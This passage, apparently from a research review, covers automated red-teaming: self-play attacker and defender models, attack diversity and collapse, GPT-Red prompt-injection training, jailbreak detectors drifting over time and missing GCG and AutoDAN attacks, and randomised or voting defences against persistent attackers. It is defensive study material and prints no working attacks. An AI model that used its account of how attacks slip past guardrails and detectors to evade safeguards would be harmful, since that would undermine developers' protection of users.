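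The defender also barely improved against new attacks. Each of its updates took about 12 training steps on at most 96 examples. It learned those examples well, but by the end the attacker's new attacks still succeeded against it 57 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 67 per cent against the frozen defender. The experiment therefore shows that a weakly adapting defender does not keep attacks varied, but not whether a stronger one would.

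The results also depend on how diversity is measured. The attacks became longer during training, and longer texts can have more similar embeddings. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final figures to 0.68 for the co-trained version, 0.57 for the frozen one and 0.84 for the slower attacker. A measure based on shared three-word phrases showed no comparable decline in diversity, because even attacks that followed the same pattern shared few of these phrases.

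### Self-play that kept attacks varied, and self-play that did not

Liu and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. Their system uses a single model as both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt. It wins if the defender produces something harmful or refuses a harmless request, and it gets an extra reward for preserving the seed's intent. In both roles, the model can reason privately before it answers.

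They compared this with training the attacker alone against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse by a measure based on embeddings. Another model sorted the attacks by tactic, and the most common tactic made up 86 per cent of the attacks from the attacker trained alone but at most 30 per cent of the self-play attacks. The training curves for diversity are averages of three runs, so they are better evidence than curves from a single run.

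But self-play without private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks, even less diverse than those from training against a fixed defender. The defender also changed during this self-play, so a changing defender alone cannot explain the variety. Private reasoning may help because the attacker can consider several approaches to a seed before choosing one, although Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

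The defenders also improved. On one test with adversarially written harmful requests, the original 14-billion-parameter model produced harmful responses 74 per cent of the time. Training it on fixed attacks reduced this to 51 per cent, and self-play reduced it to 37 per cent. Training for both versions also included ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attacks became less varied when they trained attackers with GRPO. Rather than just success or failure, their reward included one score for how harmful and detailed the defender's response was and another for how coherent the attack was and how well it stuck to its goal and assigned strategy. In co-training, attacker and defender took turns learning for 10 steps each. The attackers became very successful but tended to present their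 requests in the same few ways.

They tried to restore variety by controlling entropy, which Nowak and colleagues used to measure the diversity of genotypes. In a language model, entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A bonus for high entropy raised the final token entropy from 1.02 to 1.60 and the embedding diversity from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut attack success from 84 to 73 per cent. A larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. Another method, which rebalances the updates to keep entropy stable, changed neither diversity nor success.

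Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the entropy bonus mainly changed their wording. An attacker can spread its probability over many possible next words and still follow the same plan every time. They conclude that a remedy has to reward differences in strategy instead of wording. But all these measurements come from attackers that faced a fixed defender, so they do not show how much a defender that was also changing would have helped.

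The narrow range of attacks may have left gaps in the defence. Co-training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced the success rate of attacks from 24 to 2 per cent on one standard safety test, but only from 39 to 24 per cent on a collection of jailbreaks that people had written and shared. Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because they feared the defender would otherwise overfit to the attacker's few strategies.

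### One defender or many

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, may alter only one part of what a defender reads, such as a single search result, and can test drafts before submitting an attack. It gets a reward if the attack succeeds without breaking the rules, and the defenders get a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

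In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, led it to search for each defender's weaknesses. Suppose one defender is immune to attack A and another to attack B. An attacker trained against both needs both attacks, but an attacker trained against only the first can forget A.

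In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. At least in this case, the variety came from differences between the defenders and did not require any of them to change during training.

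Wallace and colleagues' evidence for diversity is less precise than Tava's. They judged diversity by reading attacks and checking whether the attacks transferred, without giving a diversity score, and they only briefly describe the collapse with one defender. They also report that attackers trained without a learning defender were more likely to collapse and did worse against defenders they had not trained on. This agrees with Liu and colleagues that a changing defender helps.

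Their training curves also show variety over time. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. A defender could meet many strategies over a long run even if the attacks were all alike at any given moment. This would be enough to protect it only if it remembered the earlier strategies, and many of the image classifiers forgot them. A diversity score from a single moment, such as Tava's, would not measure this variety.

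OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues tested that model in several ways on attacks it had not trained on:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, after training on the weaker half, and kinds of task left out of training | Resisted more than 50% in each test, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the scenarios of a 2025 public competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
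| Attacks that people wrote for the same competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| One class of direct prompt injection that GPT-Red had discovered | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The Hacker News (2026) also cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a benchmark of direct prompt injections one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was released four months earlier.

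These improvements are large, and leaving out whole kinds of task makes them more convincing than improvements on familiar attacks would be. But successive production models differ in many ways besides their adversarial training, and earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train every model since GPT-5.2. The best evidence that self-play itself helps comes from a smaller controlled experiment, in which defenders trained against a self-play attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn. That experiment did not compare one defender with many, so the effect of varied attacks on the final model's robustness remains unmeasured.

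In the system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, after new rounds of testing with OpenAI's latest internal attackers. OpenAI also tested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which is a check for forgetting. In a separate safety overview, it says Astra responds more safely to difficult requests written by human red teamers. Most of GPT-Red's published results are about prompt injection, but OpenAI's statements about Astra are about jailbreaks and harmful requests, so these statements do not show whether the gains against prompt injection continued.

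### Why the findings differ

The four research groups trained their models differently and also asked different questions about diversity.

| Study | How the defender changed | What earned the attacker a reward | How the study assessed diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tava | About 12 steps after every second attacker update, or not at all | Success | Against the untrained attacker |
| Liu and colleagues | At every update, since both roles share one model | Success, keeping the seed's intent, correct format | Against an attacker trained with a fixed defender |
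| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Every 10 steps in co-training, fixed in the diversity tests | Degree of success, quality of the attack | Between methods of controlling entropy |
| Wallace and colleagues | Several defenders, learning or frozen | Success within the rules | By reading attacks and testing whether they transfer |

Timing could explain part of the disagreement. If Tava had stopped after 12 iterations and compared only the moving and frozen defenders, diversity would have been 80 per cent higher with the moving one. After 24 iterations, the difference was 6 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that diversity stayed high throughout their training, but iterations in the two studies are not equivalent, and longer training might still have narrowed the attacks.

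The defenders also differed in strength. Liu and colleagues' defender improved until the attacker succeeded less often, while Tava's barely slowed the attacker. This fits the two-style example, in which weak adaptation has no lasting effect and strong adaptation preserves both styles. It would also explain why Bullwinkel and colleagues saw so little variety with a fixed defender, but not why their co-trained attackers became less varied too.

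The studies also measured different kinds of variety. Tava compared attacks written for the same request. Liu and colleagues compared attacks across many seed prompts and found that the attacker trained alone kept returning to the same few subjects, whatever the seed. It preserved the seed's intent only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of self-play's advantage may therefore come from staying on the seed's subject, which an attacker can do while using the same trick every time.

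More diverse attacks do not guarantee a better defender either. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Bullwinkel and colleagues, and both groups tested it on the same kind of adversarial request. Attacks succeeded 32 per cent of the time against Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender, which had trained against an attacker of equal size. They succeeded more often against Liu and colleagues' defender, which had trained against more diverse attacks, at 41 per cent in Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison and 49 per cent in Liu and colleagues' own tests. The two methods differ in too many ways to blame diversity for the worse result, but the quality of the attacks and the strength of the training evidently matter as well.

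A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of a changing defender from the effect of having several different defenders. It would train attackers against one frozen defender, one learning defender, several frozen defenders and several learning defenders, with the same reward and several runs of each. If attacks stayed varied against several frozen defenders but not against one learning defender, developers would do better to collect different defenders than to keep updating a single one.

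### Programs that must beat all their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied an arms race outside AI safety, in the programming game Core War. Small programs share a simulated computer's memory, and a program wins by making the others crash while it keeps running. In each round, a language model writes and modifies programs to evolve one that does well in a battle against the winners of all earlier rounds.

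Within a round, the search keeps an archive with one place for each type of behaviour, defined by how much memory a program uses and how many processes it starts. The language model modifies a program picked at random from the archive, and the new version competes only with the program in the place for its own type. So a mediocre program with unusual behaviour can survive and lead to something better later. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the archive with a single place, so all programs competed with one another, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

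Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists. Together they could defeat or tie 96 per cent of 294 programs written by people, but the average one could defeat or tie only 28 per cent. Individual programs became more general when they evolved over more rounds and against more opponents.

The winners of 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike. Their results against a fixed set of human-written programs grew more similar from round to round, while their code stayed as varied as before. Similarly, attacks in Tava's experiment had few phrases in common but followed the same pattern. The trend among winners was weak and visible only across many runs. Because it compares winners of independent runs, it does not show that variety disappeared within a run, where the archive preserved it.

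A changing set of opponents can thus push separate populations towards the same general-purpose solution. This is good for a defender, but an attacker that finds one attack that works on every defender does not need any others. GPT-Red's developers wanted defenders with different strengths so that no single attack would work on all of them.

Remembering old opponents also makes the environment change less with each round, because the newest opponent is one of two in round 2 but one of ten in round 10. In the 2014 simulations, by contrast, the tenth redrawing changes as much as the first. Training against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one produced 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Replay has a similar role in continual adversarial training.

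### Rewarding variety or forcing it

The most direct remedy for narrowing is to reward the attacker for varied attacks. Tava lists earlier red-teaming methods that reward novelty or attacks unlike past ones, and Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding strategies that the attacker has not used recently. In the example with two styles, a bonus of $k$ times the share of attacks that use the other style has the same effect as a learning defender. It preserves the weaker style only if $k$ exceeds the 10-point difference in success.

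The bonus must also measure the right kind of diversity. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) uses a system in which one model writes mathematics problems and another learns to solve them. The problem-writing model gets the most reward when the solver's answers are split, which suggests the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. It loses reward for problems that share too much wording with others in the same batch.

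Despite this penalty and a solver that kept learning, the problems lost almost all their variety between the first and second of five iterations. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the share of the solver's answers that agreed with its most common answer rose from 71 to 92 per cent, so most problems had become too easy to be useful. The usual measure of repeated wording did not change, because the writer was recycling similar questions in different words.

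Dineen and colleagues use vocabulary dropout to force variety rather than reward it. For each batch, the method blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of the writer's tokens, except for a few needed for formatting. The writer can work around any missing token, but it cannot keep relying on fixed phrases because the missing tokens change with each batch. With 25 per cent blocked, the 8-billion-parameter writer used about 50 per cent more distinct tokens overall, and the effective number of question types in its problems rose by roughly 15.

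The solver's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 39.4 to 43.8 per cent. To check whether the problems were better, Dineen and colleagues had another model verify the answers and trained a fresh model on the verified problems from each method. The fresh model scored 41.3 per cent when trained on problems generated with vocabulary dropout and 38.2 per cent when trained on those generated without it.

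The benefit depended on the models' size. With 4 billion parameters, making 15 per cent of tokens unavailable raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3 per cent, but making 25 per cent unavailable lowered it to 36.5 per cent. Dropout also hurt results when the writer was larger than the solver. The writer produced mathematics problems rather than attacks, so it is unclear whether the method would make attackers try different strategies or only vary their wording, as the entropy bonus did.

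Vocabulary dropout still allows a comparison between two kinds of change. The solver improved in response to the problems it received, as parasites respond to their hosts, but its progress did not keep the problems varied. The missing tokens changed at random, regardless of what the writer did, which is closer to the lottery in the 2014 simulations. The comparison is limited because dropout restricted what the writer could produce without changing its reward.

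None of these systems recombines two models. In the self-play studies, training adjusts each model's own parameters without a second parent, even when one model plays both roles, as in Liu and colleagues' study. GPT-Red can combine several strategies in one attack, which mixes attacks rather than models. Although one evolved program in Core War combined two well-known strategies, the language model always started from a single program. These experiments can therefore show how diversity survives or disappears, but not whether recombination would make use of it.

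Developers could test this in GPT-Red's pool of defenders by replacing some defenders with averages of others and letting the attacker search for weaknesses in all of them. They could then compare the results with those from an equally varied pool of unaveraged defenders to see whether the averages resist new attacks better than their parents do, or fail against attacks that both parents would have resisted.

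## Whether there is a best pace of change

Testing averaged defenders in GPT-Red's pool would compare mixed and unmixed defences at a single pace of change. The 2014 simulations also yield a prediction about the pace itself, which is easy to confuse with two simpler claims.

| Claim | What varies | What to measure | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower change is easier for any defender | How often attacks change | One defender's robustness | Robustness keeps rising as attacks change less often |
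| A defender should adapt at a rate that suits the attacks | How fast the defender adapts | One defender's robustness, at a given pace of attacks | Robustness peaks at a rate that depends on the attacks |
| Mixing helps most at a middle pace | How often attacks change | A mixed defender's lead over an unmixed one | The lead rises, peaks and turns negative |

Only the claim about mixing matches the biological result, because Nowak and colleagues varied the reset interval $T_r$ and measured one population's lead over another.

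### How quickly jailbreaks change

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are human-written templates that a user can combine with any harmful request.

The timing is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on which templates worked. Piet and colleagues simulated ten uses a day, choosing templates either by their total votes or by how fast they were gaining votes. Most of the data therefore show changes in the popularity of known templates, not how often people invented new ones. Another 900 or so jailbreaks, mostly from forums and prompt-sharing sites, have real dates.

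Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month and set it to flag 1 in 1,000 harmless requests by mistake. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent over the following nine months. Over the whole period it missed 4.2 per cent, while a detector retrained every week missed 0.3 per cent. The retrained detector did equally well whether it was trained on correct labels or on its own predicted labels for the new prompts. In the last month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining.

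A detector can learn from its own guesses only if most new jailbreaks resemble ones it already recognises. Learning this way became harder when Piet and colleagues gave the detector correct labels for only the first week. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 3 in 1,000 harmless requests.

| Retraining | With correct labels | With the detector's own labels |
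|---|---|---|
| Every week | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Every month | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| Every two months | 99.6 | 95.5 |
| Never | 95.5 | 95.5 |

A detector trained on its own labels did no better when updated every two months than when never updated. The interval between updates hardly mattered when the labels were correct. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that frequent updates matter most when nobody checks the labels. More frequent retraining never did worse, so the results do not show a best updating rate. Each new version trained on all the data so far, so the main drawback of frequent updates was the extra computation.

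Sudden changes are a different problem. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from the data. Among prompts that drew a harmful response, the retrained detector caught 14 per cent of the GCG attacks and 10 per cent of the AutoDAN attacks. Retraining the detector on its own labels would not help, because it would label most of these attacks harmless and then train on those errors.

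Piet and colleagues' remedy, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does. When a response is harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. This caught 79 per cent of the successful GCG attacks and 51 per cent of the successful AutoDAN attacks. It also flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

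The study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it, and its data are now three years old. Ming and colleagues' record of Sangfor's guardrail is more recent. It covers six threats, which arrived about two weeks apart on average, and each update took a day or less. Only half of the threats were new jailbreak techniques, but the record includes only threats that the company noticed, so attackers may have been inventing new methods faster than the record shows.

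In the analogy, $T_r$ measures training rather than days, so calendar dates alone are not enough to tell whether mixing would help. If a developer trains a guardrail for one day and then waits two weeks for the next threat, $T_r$ is one day of training. A population keeps evolving until the landscape changes, but a developer can stop training while a mixed defence is still ahead. Slow change would therefore not force a developer to accept the loss that recombining populations suffer when $T_r$ is longer than $t_0$.

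### Matching a learner to the pace of change

Prediction theory has a precise counterpart to the claim that a defender should adapt at a suitable rate. Herbster and Warmuth studied a learner that combines the advice of several predictors, called experts, when the best expert changes from time to time (*Tracking the Best Expert*, 1998). In AI security, the experts could be detectors that are good at recognising different attacks.

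The learner gives each of $n$ experts a weight, starting at $1/n$. Their method, called fixed share, updates the weights in two steps after every round. In the form used by Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, the steps are

$$u_i = \frac{v_i\, e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j v_j\, e^{-\eta L_j}}, \qquad v_i' = (1-\alpha)\,u_i + \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

where $v_i$ is the old weight of expert $i$, $L_i$ is its loss in that round, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first step resembles selection, because experts with a low loss gain weight. The second takes a fraction $\alpha$, the sharing rate, from every expert and divides the total equally among all of them.

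Suppose there are two experts and $\eta = 1$. Expert A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 1 in each of the first 100 rounds, and then their losses swap. Without sharing, B's weight has shrunk to $e^{-100}$ of A's by the time of the swap, so it needs another 100 rounds to match A's. With a sharing rate of 0.01, B's weight never falls below 0.005, and it overtakes A's after five rounds.

Sharing resembles mutation more than recombination. It keeps every type available but never combines two experts into a new one.

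Bousquet and Warmuth ran a larger simulation with 20,000 experts, in which the best expert changed every 200 rounds. Without sharing, the learner "gets stuck" with the first expert. With sharing, its losses rose after each change and then returned to the lowest possible rate. The learner without sharing is stuck because of the first expert's good record, which a new expert can eventually outweigh. It is not on a local peak, because no valley separates it from a better choice.

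### How much sharing is best?

Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, prove a simple limit on the learner's total loss. It applies when the loss in each round is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the learner gave to what actually happened. If the best expert changes $k$ times in $T$ rounds, then

$$L_{learner} \le L_{best} + (k+1)\ln n + k \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

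Here $L_{best}$ is the total loss of someone who knew in advance which expert to follow in each round. The term with $\ln n$ is the loss added by having to find the right expert at the start and after every change. The last two terms depend on the sharing rate. A low rate adds loss at each change, because the new best expert starts with little weight, while a high rate adds loss in all the other rounds, because it keeps taking weight from the best expert.

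The sum of these two terms is smallest at

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{T-1}$$

For 10 changes in 1,000 rounds, this is 10/999, or almost exactly 0.01.

| Sharing rate | Cost of the 10 changes | Cost of the other rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69.1 | 1.0 | 70.1 |
| 0.01 | 46.1 | 9.9 | 56.0 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 104.2 | 127.2 |

With ten experts, finding the right one each time adds 25.3, so the learner loses at most 81.3 more than $L_{best}$. Halving or doubling the best sharing rate raises the total in the table by only 3 to 6 per cent.

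The same formula supports the claim that slower change is easier. With 100 changes instead of 10, the best sharing rate is about 0.1, and the last two terms add up to 325 instead of 56.

A defender does not know in advance how often attacks will change. Monteleoni and Jaakkola's *Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences* therefore runs many copies of fixed share with different sharing rates and gives more weight to the copies that do well. This takes about 45 copies for 1,000 rounds, and the extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A simpler solution, from *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017), is to share a fraction $1/t$ in round $t$. In the example, this limits the loss from switching to about 76 without knowing $k$ or $T$.

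Too much sharing can be worse than none. Monteleoni and Jaakkola tested their method on wireless devices that save energy by sleeping between checks for messages. Although network activity varied, the best sharing rate was extremely low, and most rates performed worse than no sharing.

Very short intervals can also make sharing useless. In another of Bousquet and Warmuth's simulations, one expert was best for 200 rounds at a time and another for 50. Fixed share did worse than no sharing, even with its rate set by the formula. A rough calculation from their settings suggests that a new expert needed 80 to 100 rounds to overtake the old one, which is longer than the 50-round intervals.

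Sharing weight according to the learner's past weights, instead of equally, improved the results. Experts that had once done well kept more weight, so the learner recovered faster when one of them became best again. But this memory slightly hurt performance when ten new experts took turns being best for the first time. Replay offers defenders a similar trade-off, because it is most useful if old attacks return.

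### Why this is a different kind of match

Fixed share and the 2014 simulations both match a rate to the pace of the environment. For a given environment, fixed share varies the learner's sharing rate to find the best learner. The simulations vary the pace of the environment, with recombination either complete or absent, to find the pace at which one population has the greatest advantage over the other.

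In the example with two experts, sharing still helps when change is slow. If A and B swap every 100 rounds, a learner without sharing favours A throughout and is wrong half the time. A learner with sharing favours the wrong expert for five rounds after each swap, or 5 per cent of the time. Its lead is therefore 45 percentage points, and this grows to 49.5 points if the experts swap every 1,000 rounds. Recombination would become a disadvantage at long intervals between changes because it keeps a population on a local peak, and fixed share has no such mechanism.

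The experts in these examples also stay the same, whereas a defender's models may continue to train. Koolen and van Erven ask whether an expert that learns should use all past data or only the data since the last change. In their artificial examples, old data that followed a different pattern made predictions much worse. When one pattern holds throughout, all the data help. Fixed share alone does not specify which data the defender's models should learn from.

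### Organisms that switch type at random

Some organisms have a biological version of the sharing rate. Kardar (2007) explains that genetically identical bacteria can differ because certain genes are switched on in some cells and off in others, and that descendants can inherit these states. *Stochastic Gene Expression in Fluctuating Environments* notes that a population in a fixed environment grows fastest if every cell is of the fastest-growing type, so this variety can slow growth when the environment doesn't change.

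*Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments* (Kussell and Leibler, 2005) compares cells that sense the environment and respond with cells that switch type at random, so that some are always ready for different conditions. Random switching can be better if the environment changes rarely, because sensing uses resources even when nothing changes. The best switching rates reflect how long each environment usually lasts and which one tends to follow it.

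A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each environment lasts $\tau$ generations and suits only one of two types. If a fraction $H$ of cells switches type each generation, the population loses about $H\tau$ in growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, before the next change. After the change, only a share of about $H$ is of the right type, which costs about $\ln(1/H)$. The total is

$$C(H) = H\tau + \ln\frac{1}{H}$$

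and it is smallest at $H = 1/\tau$. If environments last 100 generations, 1 per cent of cells should switch per generation. The cost is then 5.6 per change, the same as in the fixed-share example, where 10 changes cost 56. Both calculations balance the cost of keeping a reserve against the cost of being unprepared.

For AI defenders, sensing corresponds to monitoring for new attacks, and random switching corresponds to keeping some defences that are useless against current attacks. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed most attacks of an unfamiliar kind, which shows why keeping such defences might be useful. But the cells in Kussell and Leibler's model reproduce without recombining, so the result supports choosing a suitable rate of adaptation, not mixing defences.

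### An experiment on mixing and pace

None of the merging or self-play studies described earlier both varied the interval between attack changes and compared mixed with unmixed defenders. The following experiment is therefore a proposal. Image classifiers would be a good starting point because they take little compute to train and an experimenter can run the same attacks on every model.

All the defenders would start from the same model and use the same total computation, including the computation spent on merging and choosing models:

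- **Merged group:** four models train separately, and at regular intervals merged versions of pairs replace them.
- **Unmerged group:** four models train in the same way but never merge.
- **Single line:** one model gets all the computation.

The unmerged group is necessary because variety alone might help. Each group would be represented by the model that does best on a separate set of attacked images. The experimenter should try both averaging parameters and exchanging whole blocks of them, since averaging reduces variety in a way that recombination does not.

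The first stage would find $t_{max}$ and $t_0$ by training against a fixed set of attacks and recording the merged group's lead over each of the other groups throughout. If the lead never vanishes, there is no sign of the trapping that makes recombination harmful, and no reason to expect mixing to become a handicap when the attacks change at long intervals.

In the second stage, the attacks would change at intervals ranging from well below $t_{max}$ to well above $t_0$. The first-stage results can be used to predict the average lead from merging at each interval. Suppose merging has no effect for the first 500 training steps, then gives a lead of 4 percentage points until step 2,000 and a deficit of 1 point after that. If every change of attack restarts this pattern, the average leads are as follows.

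| Average steps between changes | Lead with random intervals | Lead with regular intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8,000 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 16,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The best pace depends on the schedule. The best average interval is shorter here when intervals are random, as they were for Nowak and colleagues, because some last much longer than the average. In both columns, merging still helps at 4,000 steps, which is twice $t_0$. An experimenter who expected the lead to turn negative exactly at $t_0$ might wrongly reject the theory.

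Real networks may depart from this prediction because their training on earlier attacks affects how they learn to resist later ones. Skills learned on earlier attacks could give all the defenders a head start, while abrupt changes could make them less able to learn. To check this, the experimenter could train fresh copies of the starting model at each change, using the same three methods. If the fresh copies matched the prediction and the continuing models did not, the earlier training would explain the difference.

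The experiment would need many runs and dozens of attacks, presented in a different order in each run and different enough that each change sets the defenders back. If results typically varied by 2 points from run to run, the difference between two methods would still have a standard error of about 0.7 points after 16 independent runs of each. That many runs might be enough to detect a lead of 3 points, but not to locate the peak precisely.

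A schedule set in advance would reproduce the random changes of the 2014 simulations. In a second version, the experimenter could choose whichever unused attack works best against the current defenders, as parasites adapt to common hosts. The merged and unmerged groups would then face different attacks, so the experimenter would also have to test their final models on the same set of attacks.

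## Where evolutionary fitness and security differ

Merged defenders could win that experiment and still be no safer to use. The experiment would measure robustness on average, much as Nowak and colleagues measured average fitness, whereas a developer wants security against people who choose how to attack. The assumptions that connect the two are easier to see when the analogy is written out as an argument:

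1. In a changing environment, recombination can keep a population's average fitness above that of a population that only mutates. Its lead is largest when the environment changes about as often as populations would otherwise get trapped.
2. Defended models get trapped, and benefit from mixing, in much the same way.
3. A population's average fitness is comparable to a model's security.
4. The environment changes without aiming at the defender.
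5. A defender may forget past environments at no cost.
6. Selection removes failures at a bearable cost.
7. Therefore, mixing defences makes models more secure while attacks keep changing, and does so most at a middle pace.

Simulations support premise 1, and the evidence on premise 2 is mixed. Premises 3 to 6 concern fitness, and each could be false for AI models. They hold automatically in the 2014 simulations because the program measures success by average fitness, redraws the landscape at random, never reuses an old one and adds no penalty for an individual that fails.

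### Averages and determined attackers

Average robustness is a good measure of security when attacks are casual and every success does about the same small amount of harm. For example, if 10,000 people each paste in a copied jailbreak once, a guardrail that stops 95 per cent of these attempts instead of 90 per cent cuts the number of harmful answers from 1,000 to 500.

Average resistance is misleading when attackers can choose their attack or try again. Suppose there are three defenders and three attacks, and each attack defeats a different defender and no others. Each defender resists two of the three attacks, so each attack fails two times in three on average. The attacker's chance of success still depends greatly on how the developer uses the defenders.

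| Defence | Chance that one try succeeds | Chance of at least one success in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| One defender, and the attacker knows which | 100% | 100% |
| One defender, and the attacker does not know which | 33% | 100% |
| A new random defender for each try | 33% | 87% |
| All three defenders vote on each try | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who does not know which defender is in use can try all three attacks, and one will work. If the system instead picks a defender at random for each try, the chance that five tries all fail is (2/3)<sup>5</sup>, or about 13 per cent. A majority vote among the three defenders stops all three attacks because each attack fools only one defender, but voting takes three times the computation and would fail against a new attack that fooled two.

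If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 10 per cent, the chance $p$ that each independent attempt succeeds must be under 2.1 per cent for five attempts and under about 1 in 9,500 for a thousand. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts will almost certainly fail at least once against an attacker who makes a thousand independent ones.

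Randomness makes the tries independent. A fixed model that never gives in on two thirds of harmful requests and always gives in on the rest has the same average robustness as the random defender, 67 per cent. But an attacker who wants one particular answer from the fixed model has a 33 per cent chance of getting it, however often they ask. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, therefore advise developers to avoid randomness where possible if attackers can inspect the defence.

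Nowak and colleagues suggest that the fitness of the best individual may be an even better predictor than average fitness of which population adapts better, because very fit mutants are likely to take over. One excellent member can therefore be enough for a population to do well, but one excellent model isn't enough for a developer who offers several if an attacker is free to pick the weakest.

### Choosing a defender at random

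On a single try, the random defender still cuts the attacker's chance of success from certainty to a third. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled this advantage as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, which could represent limited computation or the risk of detection. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises. The attacker moves inputs just across the classifier's decision boundary, the defender does better by relabelling the area where those inputs land, and the attacker then has a reason to move them differently. For any single classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case.

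*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker randomise too, and proves that an approximate equilibrium then always exists. It illustrates the value of randomness with points on a line. Half the data are at 0 and labelled −1. The other half are labelled +1 and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1.

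One classifier labels points +1 only to the left of −0.5, and another only to the right of 0.5. An attacker who knows which one is in use can make it misclassify every point. If a coin toss picks the classifier, the attacker has to guess whether to push the points at 0 to the left or to the right. Half of these attacks fail, so the error rate falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

How much a mixture gains depends on whether one attack can fool several members at once. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula:

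$$R_{mix} = \bar{R} - \bar{\pi}$$

Here $R_{mix}$ is the mixture's error rate under the best attack, and $\bar{R}$ is the average error rate of its members when the attacker can tailor an attack to each. For a single input, the gap $\pi$ is the share of members that an attacker can fool with separate attacks, minus the largest share that a single attack can fool, and $\bar{\pi}$ is its average over inputs. An attacker can fool each of the three defenders in the table, but no single attack fools more than one, so the gap is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ and the mixture's error is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. If one attack fooled all three, the gap would be zero and randomising would not reduce the error.

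They also proved that when there are only two possible answers, a weighted vote of the mixture's members can always produce a deterministic classifier that does at least as well as the mixture. In the example with points on a line, the rule "answer +1 only if both classifiers do" always gives −1, because they never both answer +1. It is wrong about half the data, which is better than 75 per cent. But it is useless as a classifier because it gives every input the same answer, so worst-case error rate is a poor guide to everyday performance. Pinot and colleagues reached a different conclusion because their model penalizes the attacker for changing inputs.

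A guardrail that either blocks or allows a prompt also has two possible answers. If the result for small changes in numerical data also holds for changes in text, a developer with several guardrails and enough computing power to run them all should let them vote instead of picking one at random. With more than two classes, randomness can matter more. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which it substantially lowers the best achievable error.

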